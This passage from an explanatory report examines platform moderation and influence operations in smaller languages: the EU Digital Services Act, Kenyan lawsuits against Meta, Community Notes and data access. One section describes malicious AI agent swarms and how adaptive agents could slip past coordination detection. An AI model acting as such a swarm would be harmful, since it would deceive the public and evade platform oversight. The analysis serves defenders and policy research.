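Deciding whether accounts broke a platform's rules may also require reading their posts. Meta's ban on coordinated inauthentic behaviour depends on deception, so Meta can enforce it without judging each post, but rules on hate speech and incitement depend on meaning. In *Manufactured Divisiveness*, Ferrara (2026) examined seven known campaigns and found that only about half of the 5,457 posts that software had identified as hostile attacked people for their identity. The rest attacked political opponents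 or foreign governments, which hate-speech rules often allow. Three experts who judged a set of difficult posts in English agreed only moderately, scoring 0.37 to 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reviewers working from a poor translation would probably agree even less.

### What outside researchers can still see

Platforms have the records needed to detect coordination, but outside researchers have lost much of their access to them. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024. X charges for data, at prices that Pote and colleagues call "extremely expensive", and no longer shows which app sent a post. The company also no longer provides Twitter's archive of past operations. Researchers can still use copies, which is one reason methods published in 2026 rely on campaigns that Twitter removed by 2021.

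Some researchers track false stories with less data. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) describes how a Clemson University team tracked 11 false stories that the Russian campaign Storm-1516 spread about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. The team mostly counted posts on X instead of collecting them. For example, hardly any posts mentioned both Zelenskyy and the jeweller Cartier before a false story about his wife's shopping, so the team could measure the story's spread by the sudden rise in posts with both words. On average, a story made up about 8% of the conversation about Zelenskyy in the following week.

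This kind of counting measures how far a story spreads, but it cannot identify coordinated accounts. It also works only with a distinctive word that people spell consistently. A foreign brand name might work in any language, but an ordinary Quechua word would be much harder to count because it has many forms and spellings.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act is meant to improve researchers' access to data by obliging services with more than 45 million users in the EU to provide it to those who study systemic risks there. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports on a conference talk that put the number of such services at about 25 and described the access as helpful but imperfect. In August 2026, the EU added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, which counts as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

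The system is still being set up. In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to meet its transparency and data access duties (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has until mid-January 2027 to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE*, 2026). Slovenia's regulator scheduled a session for 2 December to explain to researchers how to get data (Hunsky, *AKOS*, 2026).

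The law also never defines "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that this lets companies offer only ready-made, anonymised totals. Totals would be enough to count mentions of Cartier, but measuring how similar two accounts are requires knowing what each one shared.

Article 40 should be more useful for Irish or Maltese than for Igbo, because it covers risks in the EU. A researcher might use it to study Tigrinya posts that reach Eritreans in Germany, but would have a weaker case for posts that circulate only in Ethiopia.

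### What AI companies can see

When operators use a commercial chatbot, the company that runs it can see their prompts as well as the results. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind a covert pro-Russian operation. According to an article on the Israeli news site ynet (גינזבורג, 2026, *OpenAI חשפה*), the operators wrote their prompts in Russian and asked for wording that would not reveal the writer as a Russian speaker. They also ran a fake research institute that posed as Israeli. Of 36 articles the institute attributed to academics and public figures, 34 were copied from elsewhere.

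Prompts can help investigators understand an operation that posts in a language few of them read. If a Russian operator asks an AI model in Russian for comments in Hausa, an investigator who reads Russian but not Hausa can understand the plan. This helps less with domestic campaigns, whose operators may write their prompts in the local language. For example, the Philippine marketing firm that OpenAI exposed in 2025 produced comments in English and Taglish.

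AI companies may still need a lead from outside. In the Russian case, OpenAI found suspicious material on social media and traced it back to the ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI would be less likely to find such material in a language that few investigators follow. The languages in companies' announcements therefore partly reflect what their investigators can find and which cases the companies choose to publish.

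Operators can avoid this scrutiny by running an open model on their own machines. Schroeder and colleagues cite experiments in which small models on ordinary hardware wrote short political messages in the voices of invented people. They add that nobody has tested such models in real coordinated campaigns. Open models lag furthest behind commercial ones in small languages, as described earlier, so operators in those languages have some reason to keep using commercial models, where companies can observe them.

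### AI swarms and the shortage of language data

In an October 2026 paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues consider a more automated threat, the malicious AI swarm. They define it as a coordinated system of AI agents that keep partly stable identities or roles, act on shared information, adapt to what happens around them and pursue a shared influence goal with some independence from people. By this definition, neither a large amount of AI-written propaganda nor a set of fake accounts that repost messages from a central source on a schedule is a swarm.

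They distinguish four levels of automation:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | Writes, translates or rewords messages for human operators |
| Coordinated personas | Gives several accounts distinct identities, under close human direction |
| Adaptive campaign | Changes messages or targets in response to reactions, with less supervision |
| Goal-revising swarm | Also changes its own intermediate goals and reassigns tasks among agents |

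CopyCop's rewritten news belongs on the first level. Schroeder and colleagues call the fourth level speculative and found no clear evidence that autonomous swarms operate at scale. They expect campaigns that combine people and AI to come first, and these could build on existing networks. In Ethiopia, for example, the government already has what researchers call a "media army" of paid activists and influencers, and AI could help such a network produce and test messages faster.

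Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms look for signs of organisation, such as timing and shared narratives, instead of only judging whether posts are true. Swarms could make those signs harder to find, because agents that adapt to their surroundings don't have to post the same thing at the same time. Suspending accounts can also provoke a government. During Uganda's 2021 election, Facebook suspended accounts linked to the government, and Ugandans then lost access to Facebook.

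The paper also argues that scarce language data creates a "double asymmetry". Models that write poor Tigrinya or Bambara make autonomous campaigns in those languages less convincing. But the same shortage weakens the software that moderates posts, checks claims and detects coordination.

The shortage probably hurts defenders more than attackers. An attacker can hire one local speaker, mix languages, use images or switch to French or another dominant language. A platform has to recognise all of these, in every language its users write. Detection based on links and timing avoids part of the problem, but the Telegram test suggests it works worst against campaigns that use AI to vary their behaviour. Platforms will need better language models or more people who can read the posts to detect those campaigns.

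## Laws, lawsuits and fact-checking in smaller languages

Outside a few markets, platforms have had little legal reason to hire people who can read posts in smaller languages. The EU's Digital Services Act gives them some reason to do so, and lawsuits in Kenya may give them another. Platforms have left much of the work of judging false claims to outside fact-checkers and ordinary users, who are also scarce in these languages.

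### What the Digital Services Act requires

The strictest duties in the EU's Digital Services Act apply only to the largest services. Article 34 requires them to assess how they could contribute to systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, and to take regional and linguistic differences into account. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks, for instance by changing how they moderate. Neither article sets a minimum number of moderators for any language.

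Article 42 requires platforms to report the moderator counts discussed earlier and the accuracy of their automated systems in each official language. The European Commission's template lists only the EU's 24 official languages, so a platform can complete it without disclosing anything about Catalan, which has more speakers than Danish. Basque, Breton and Sámi are also missing, as are most languages spoken by migrants from outside the EU, such as Arabic, Turkish and Tigrinya. Erdocia and Walsh cite research that found inconsistent moderation between Spanish and Catalan, but platforms do not have to publish the figures that would show the size of the difference.

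### The first reports in a common format

Early reports under the Act were hard to compare because each platform used its own format. The Commission introduced a common one in July 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the first reports to use it, which eight platforms published for the second half of 2025. This is how the platforms reported the accuracy of their automated moderation:

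| Platform | Breakdown | Overall precision | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 24 languages | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 24 languages | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages | 98% | 87% |
| X | 7 languages | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| TikTok | By country | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Snapchat | By country | 94% | 95% |
| YouTube (user content) | By country | 86% | 0.15% |
| Pinterest | None | 96% | 93% |

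(The paper contradicts itself about LinkedIn, which it elsewhere describes as reporting by country.)

Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages. X left out 17. Snapchat used countries as a substitute, explaining that it does not generally track the language of posts and that some content has no language. Country figures are a poor substitute for data on small languages, because a figure for Ireland mostly describes English posts and one for Spain combines Catalan and Basque with Spanish.

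The table leaves out a third measure, accuracy, which is the share of all posts that the software classifies correctly. Facebook and Instagram both reported 100%, but a platform can report that figure and still miss half of the harmful posts. Suppose 100 of a million posts break a rule, and the software catches 52 of them and wrongly flags two harmless ones. Its recall is 52% and its precision 96%, much like Facebook's, but it classifies 99.995% of all posts correctly. Software that flagged nothing would classify 99.99% correctly. A regulator who looked only at accuracy could therefore conclude that a platform moderates Maltese as well as German, even if its software catches almost nothing in Maltese.

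Recall would be the best of these figures for comparing languages, but platforms seem to measure it differently. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for user content and 99.96% for adverts. The first figure is so low that it probably measures something other than the share of harmful content that YouTube's software catches. X reported near-perfect recall, but the Twitter audit described earlier found 80% of hateful tweets still online after five months. The audit predates these reports by three years and covers only hate speech, which may explain some of the difference. A company can also get a high recall by counting only the harmful posts it already knows about.

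Platforms must also submit a record of each moderation decision to a Commission database, and these records often conflict with the reports. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. YouTube reported taking 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative under its own rules, but the database contained only about 170,000. Trujillo and colleagues cannot tell which source is right and advise caution in using either. They say the Commission could fix the missing language figures by enforcing its existing instructions, for instance by having software reject incomplete reports.

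### Enforcement in the EU

The Commission has acted against large platforms, but apparently not over how they treat smaller languages. It fined X €120 million in late 2025 (EU DisinfoLab, *Disinfo Update*, 2026). In October 2025 it accused Meta of failing to police illegal content (The Irish Times, *EU accuses Meta of failing to police illegal content online*, 2025). Specialists at Erdocia and Walsh's workshop said harm in a minority language had not yet led to any enforcement.

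One obstacle for regulators is that platforms do not have to publish the figures needed to show that they had neglected a language such as Catalan. The Commission can demand internal data, but it first needs a reason to ask, which complaints from users could provide. Many platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland, which gives the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, unusual influence over enforcement. In October 2026 X lost an Irish High Court challenge to how the regulator handles complaints about social media platforms. The ruling should help people who complain in any language, though a complaint about one post is weak evidence of a systemic failure.

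### The Kenyan case about Ethiopian posts

Facebook users in Ethiopia cannot rely on the Digital Services Act. Abrham Meareg, son of the murdered chemistry professor Meareg Amare, instead sued Meta in Kenya, where its contractor Sama ran a centre that reviewed posts from the region. He filed the case in December 2022 with Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian who has worked for Amnesty International, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. Facebook posts falsely accused Tekle of being an agent of the Tigray People's Liberation Front, and he says he cannot safely return to Ethiopia.

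The petitioners argue that Facebook's ranking system spread hateful posts and that Meta removed them too slowly or not at all. They want Meta to stop promoting such posts and to hire enough moderators who know the region's languages and cultures. They also want a fund for victims. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* gives its size as 1.6 billion, apparently in dollars, while Africanews' *Court allows case of promoting Ethiopia violence against Facebook to proceed* (2025) gives $2.4 billion.

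Meta argued that the Kenyan constitution does not apply to harm in Ethiopia, that it has no employees in Kenya, and that Facebook's terms of service require disputes to go to American courts. In April 2025 the High Court refused to dismiss the case. It held that alleged violations of basic rights went beyond a contract dispute, and that only a trial could settle how closely Meta's conduct was connected to Kenya. The court also found the legal questions important enough for a bench of at least three judges, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025).

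One of those questions is whether Facebook's algorithms discriminate between regions. To answer it, the judges would have to compare how Meta treats posts in different places, which could force the company to disclose figures that outsiders have never seen. A ruling against Meta could make it legally liable for weak moderation in Amharic or Tigrinya.

That is still a long way off. Meta sought permission to appeal, according to Amnesty International USA. In November 2026, almost four years after the case began, the petitioners were still trying to add new evidence, and the court had set a hearing on Meta's objections for 12 November, according to *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026). By then the truce that ended the Tigray war had collapsed, so any order to improve moderation may come too late to help in another round of fighting.

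Gathimba also writes that the court based its jurisdiction on the Nairobi review centre, which was open when the petitioners filed their case. If other courts reason the same way, a company that hires local moderators makes itself easier to sue. It could avoid that risk by reviewing African languages elsewhere or by using software instead. A law based on where users live, like the EU's, does not create this incentive.

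### The moderators' lawsuits

Content moderators in Nairobi have brought separate cases in Kenya's labour court. Daniel Motaung, a former Sama moderator from South Africa, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting. In January 2023 Meta decided to close the Nairobi centre, and more than 200 people lost their jobs. That March, 183 moderators sued, saying that Sama had dismissed them for trying to organise a union and that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

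Meta replied that it had no registered business in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. The labour court refused to drop Meta from either case. In the second case, a judge called Meta the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked in Facebook's own software. Settlement talks failed in 2023, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that both cases could go to trial.

In April 2026 the labour court ordered a Meta director and several witnesses for Sama to answer questions about their sworn statements, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The moderators say Meta's statement is misleading about its role in hiring and dismissing them. The court had not set a date for the main hearing. Another 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn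 over trauma, exploitation claims*. In November 2026 The Oversight Lab, a rights group that works on African technology, called for compensation and tighter rules for outsourcing firms, according to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026).

These cases are about working conditions, but they could affect how well Meta moderates African languages. If the company had to pay for better care and more secure jobs, reviewers might stay longer and learn more about the places they cover. Human review would also cost more, and Meta already plans to replace much of it with AI.

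### What Meta changed in January 2025

Under Meta's fact-checking programme, independent organisations judge whether posts are true, and Meta decides what to do about those they rate false. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said that ending the programme in the United States would "dramatically reduce the amount of censorship". Meta replaced it there with Community Notes, a system X already used, in which users write notes to correct or explain posts.

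Meta limited this change to the United States, unlike the enforcement cuts described earlier. In the EU, it still works with certified fact-checkers, who can rate content false, partly false, altered or missing context, according to disinfocode.eu, which publishes platforms' reports under the EU's disinformation code. Meta is considering Community Notes for other countries. By the end of 2025, its Oversight Board had agreed to advise on a global expansion, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*.

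Fact-checks and notes can replace company review only for misleading claims. Platforms need to remove a post that urges people to kill their neighbours, because a note beneath it would not help much.

### Why notes need agreement between opponents

If a simple majority could approve a note, the largest political group on a platform could attach its opinions to everyone else's posts. Community Notes tries to prevent this by publishing a note only when people who usually disagree both find it helpful. X's software estimates who usually disagrees from past ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. In simplified form, it assumes that:

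expected rating = average rating + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software chooses the values that best explain all the ratings, and publishes notes whose helpfulness is high enough. Suppose 1 means helpful, 0 means unhelpful, the average rating is 0.5 and all raters are equally generous. Half the raters have a viewpoint of +1 and the other half have a viewpoint of −1. If the +1 raters give a note 1 and the −1 raters give it 0, a viewpoint of 0.5 for the note explains every rating, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The software therefore gives the note a helpfulness of zero and doesn't publish it. If everybody rates the note 1, viewpoint can't explain the agreement, so the software gives it a helpfulness of 0.5.

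Now suppose only five people rate the note, all with a viewpoint of +1, and all rate it 1. A helpful note and a partisan note would produce the same ratings. The software is designed to favour the partisan explanation in such cases, so the note stays hidden even if it is accurate.

Small language communities will have this problem often. Suppose one user in 1,000 rates notes and 5% of those raters see any particular note. The note would get about 1,000 ratings in a language with 20 million users on the platform, but only one in a language with 20,000 users. The software also can't estimate a rater's viewpoint until that person has rated many other notes, and a small language may not have many.

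Even in a large community, raters can disagree about many things but not about the subject of a note. In Myanmar, people who disagreed about the army could still agree that the Rohingya were foreigners. If the software had measured viewpoints by opinions of the army, it might have treated a hostile note about the Rohingya as common ground and published it. There would have been too few Rohingya raters to prevent this.

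The evidence on how notes work in different languages is indirect. Erdocia and Walsh describe a study by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita, which found that The Journal was at times among the fact-checkers cited most often in X's notes worldwide. The Journal is small and mostly covers Ireland, so they take its prominence as a sign of how little fact-checking is available outside English. It could also mean that more people write notes in English. Either way, notes depend partly on professional fact-checking. If a platform stops paying fact-checkers, note writers will have fewer sources to cite. This matters most in languages with only one or two fact-checking organisations. A better study would compare how many proposed notes reach readers in each language, and how quickly.

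### English corrections and Mandarin videos in Singapore

Corrections also have to reach the people who saw the false claim. Singapore's official languages are English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil, and almost half of its residents speak mainly English at home. Since late 2025, channels on YouTube and TikTok have published hundreds of sensational Chinese-language videos, some of which claim that the country's leadership is in turmoil. *The Trouble When Fact-Checking is In English and Social Media Isn’t* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, reports that AI can write, voice, edit and caption a 20-minute video for $1 to $2. Different channels often use the same script word for word.

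The commentary argues that fact-checkers and security experts mostly watch English-language content, so they miss early signs of a campaign in other languages. A correction in English may never reach someone who watched the video in Mandarin. If it does, the video's makers can call it an attempt by an English-speaking elite to suppress the truth. RSIS recommends monitoring all four languages with the help of language models developed in Asia. It also recommends that trusted Mandarin, Malay and Tamil speakers respond on the apps where the videos circulate and warn people about the tactics in advance.

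Mandarin is not a low-resource language, and language models handle it well. Singapore's weakness is that too few people monitor and respond to Mandarin content, and better classifiers alone would not fix that. RSIS also says that the videos benefit from weaker moderation outside English, but it does not test this. It acknowledges that the makers may want political influence, advertising income or an audience for later scams. A large Chinese-speaking audience would attract people with any of these motives, however well YouTube moderated Mandarin. Most of the videos are also legal, so a platform might leave them up even if its moderators fully understood them.

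### Moderators by risk instead of market size

In July 2026, Erdocia and Walsh of Dublin City University proposed that platforms allocate moderation according to the risk of harm to a language community rather than its market size. They want regulators to treat a persistent failure to moderate unofficial languages as a systemic risk under the Digital Services Act. Their proposal would also require platforms to publish their moderation resources and results by language and disclose when they rely on machine translation.

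The proposal does not define how to measure risk, and the choice of measure makes a large difference. Suppose a platform has 100 moderators for two languages:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 90 million | 10 million |
| Harmful posts | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Harmful posts that the platform detects | 45,000 | 9,000 |
| Moderators, if divided by number of posts | 90 | 10 |
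| Moderators, if divided by detected harm | 83 | 17 |
| Moderators, if divided by actual harm | 50 | 50 |

A platform that measured risk by the harm it already detects would keep neglecting the languages it moderates worst. To avoid this, it would have to label random samples of posts. At the rate found in the Twitter audit, 10,000 posts would include about 29 hateful ones, enough to estimate that roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of all posts are hateful. If three native speakers each checked every post in the sample, at 100 posts an hour, the work would take 300 hours and cost $6,000 at $20 an hour. A platform could afford this for hundreds of languages. It would still have to decide how to weigh a threat during a war against an insult in peacetime, which is partly a political judgment.

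Erdocia and Walsh also describe guidelines for Ecuador's courts that forbid any use of AI in cases involving speakers of Kichwa or Shuar, two indigenous languages, until a model is shown to work as reliably in them as in Spanish. A similar rule could stop platforms from automatically removing posts in a language until their software passed a test in it. The rule would work only if human reviewers took over in the meantime, because otherwise harmful posts would stay up along with harmless ones.

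### Cost, wrongful removal and government pressure

Cost is a weaker objection than companies suggest, at least for large languages. In the simulation described earlier, much better hate-speech moderation cost a few percent of Twitter's revenue. Small languages have fewer posts to review, but each needs at least a few reviewers, and a platform may earn almost nothing from the language's speakers. Without a legal duty or outside funding, a company has little financial reason to pay for those reviewers. If the total budget stays fixed, assigning reviewers by risk would also take some away from larger languages, whose speakers may object.

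More enforcement can also mean more wrongful removals. In 2025 the Oversight Board took up a case about "tugeges", a word in Kikuyu, one of Kenya's main languages. Meta treats the word as a slur that means "retarded Kikuyu". The Legal Journal on Technology's *Public Comment* (2025) calls this an extreme misinterpretation and says that Kenyan authorities see the word more as a political label for blind followers. If that is right, Meta's enforcement in Kikuyu restricted ordinary political criticism. A platform that bans words without asking enough local speakers can make moderation worse. Better data on wrongful removals in each language and appeals reviewed by someone who knows the language would help to detect such mistakes.

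The most serious objection to better moderation in smaller languages is that governments could use it to silence critics. A platform that can reliably find and remove Amharic posts can also remove criticism of Ethiopia's government, if that government has enough power over the platform. Some Quechua speakers already use their language to avoid moderation, and dissidents elsewhere may do the same. Meta restricted over 27 million items on Facebook and Instagram under local laws in the second half of 2025, down from over 35 million in the first half, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*. In a few countries, including Indonesia, it blocks posts automatically because the law requires it. Governments can therefore already make a platform block posts on a very large scale, though these totals do not show how many of the items were political.

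The European Commission denies that its Digital Services Act is a form of censorship. A spokesperson quoted in The Irish Times said that the Act protects free speech because it lets people challenge platforms' decisions. That defence is reasonable where courts and regulators are independent, but a government could copy the Act's duties and leave out the right to appeal. Courts can also limit government power directly. Kenya's High Court struck down powers to block websites without a court order, as Gitonga reports in *Court strikes down powers to block websites without court approval*. In countries without such courts, platforms could at least publish each government's removal requests by language, so that outsiders could see whether better moderation was mainly being used against critics.
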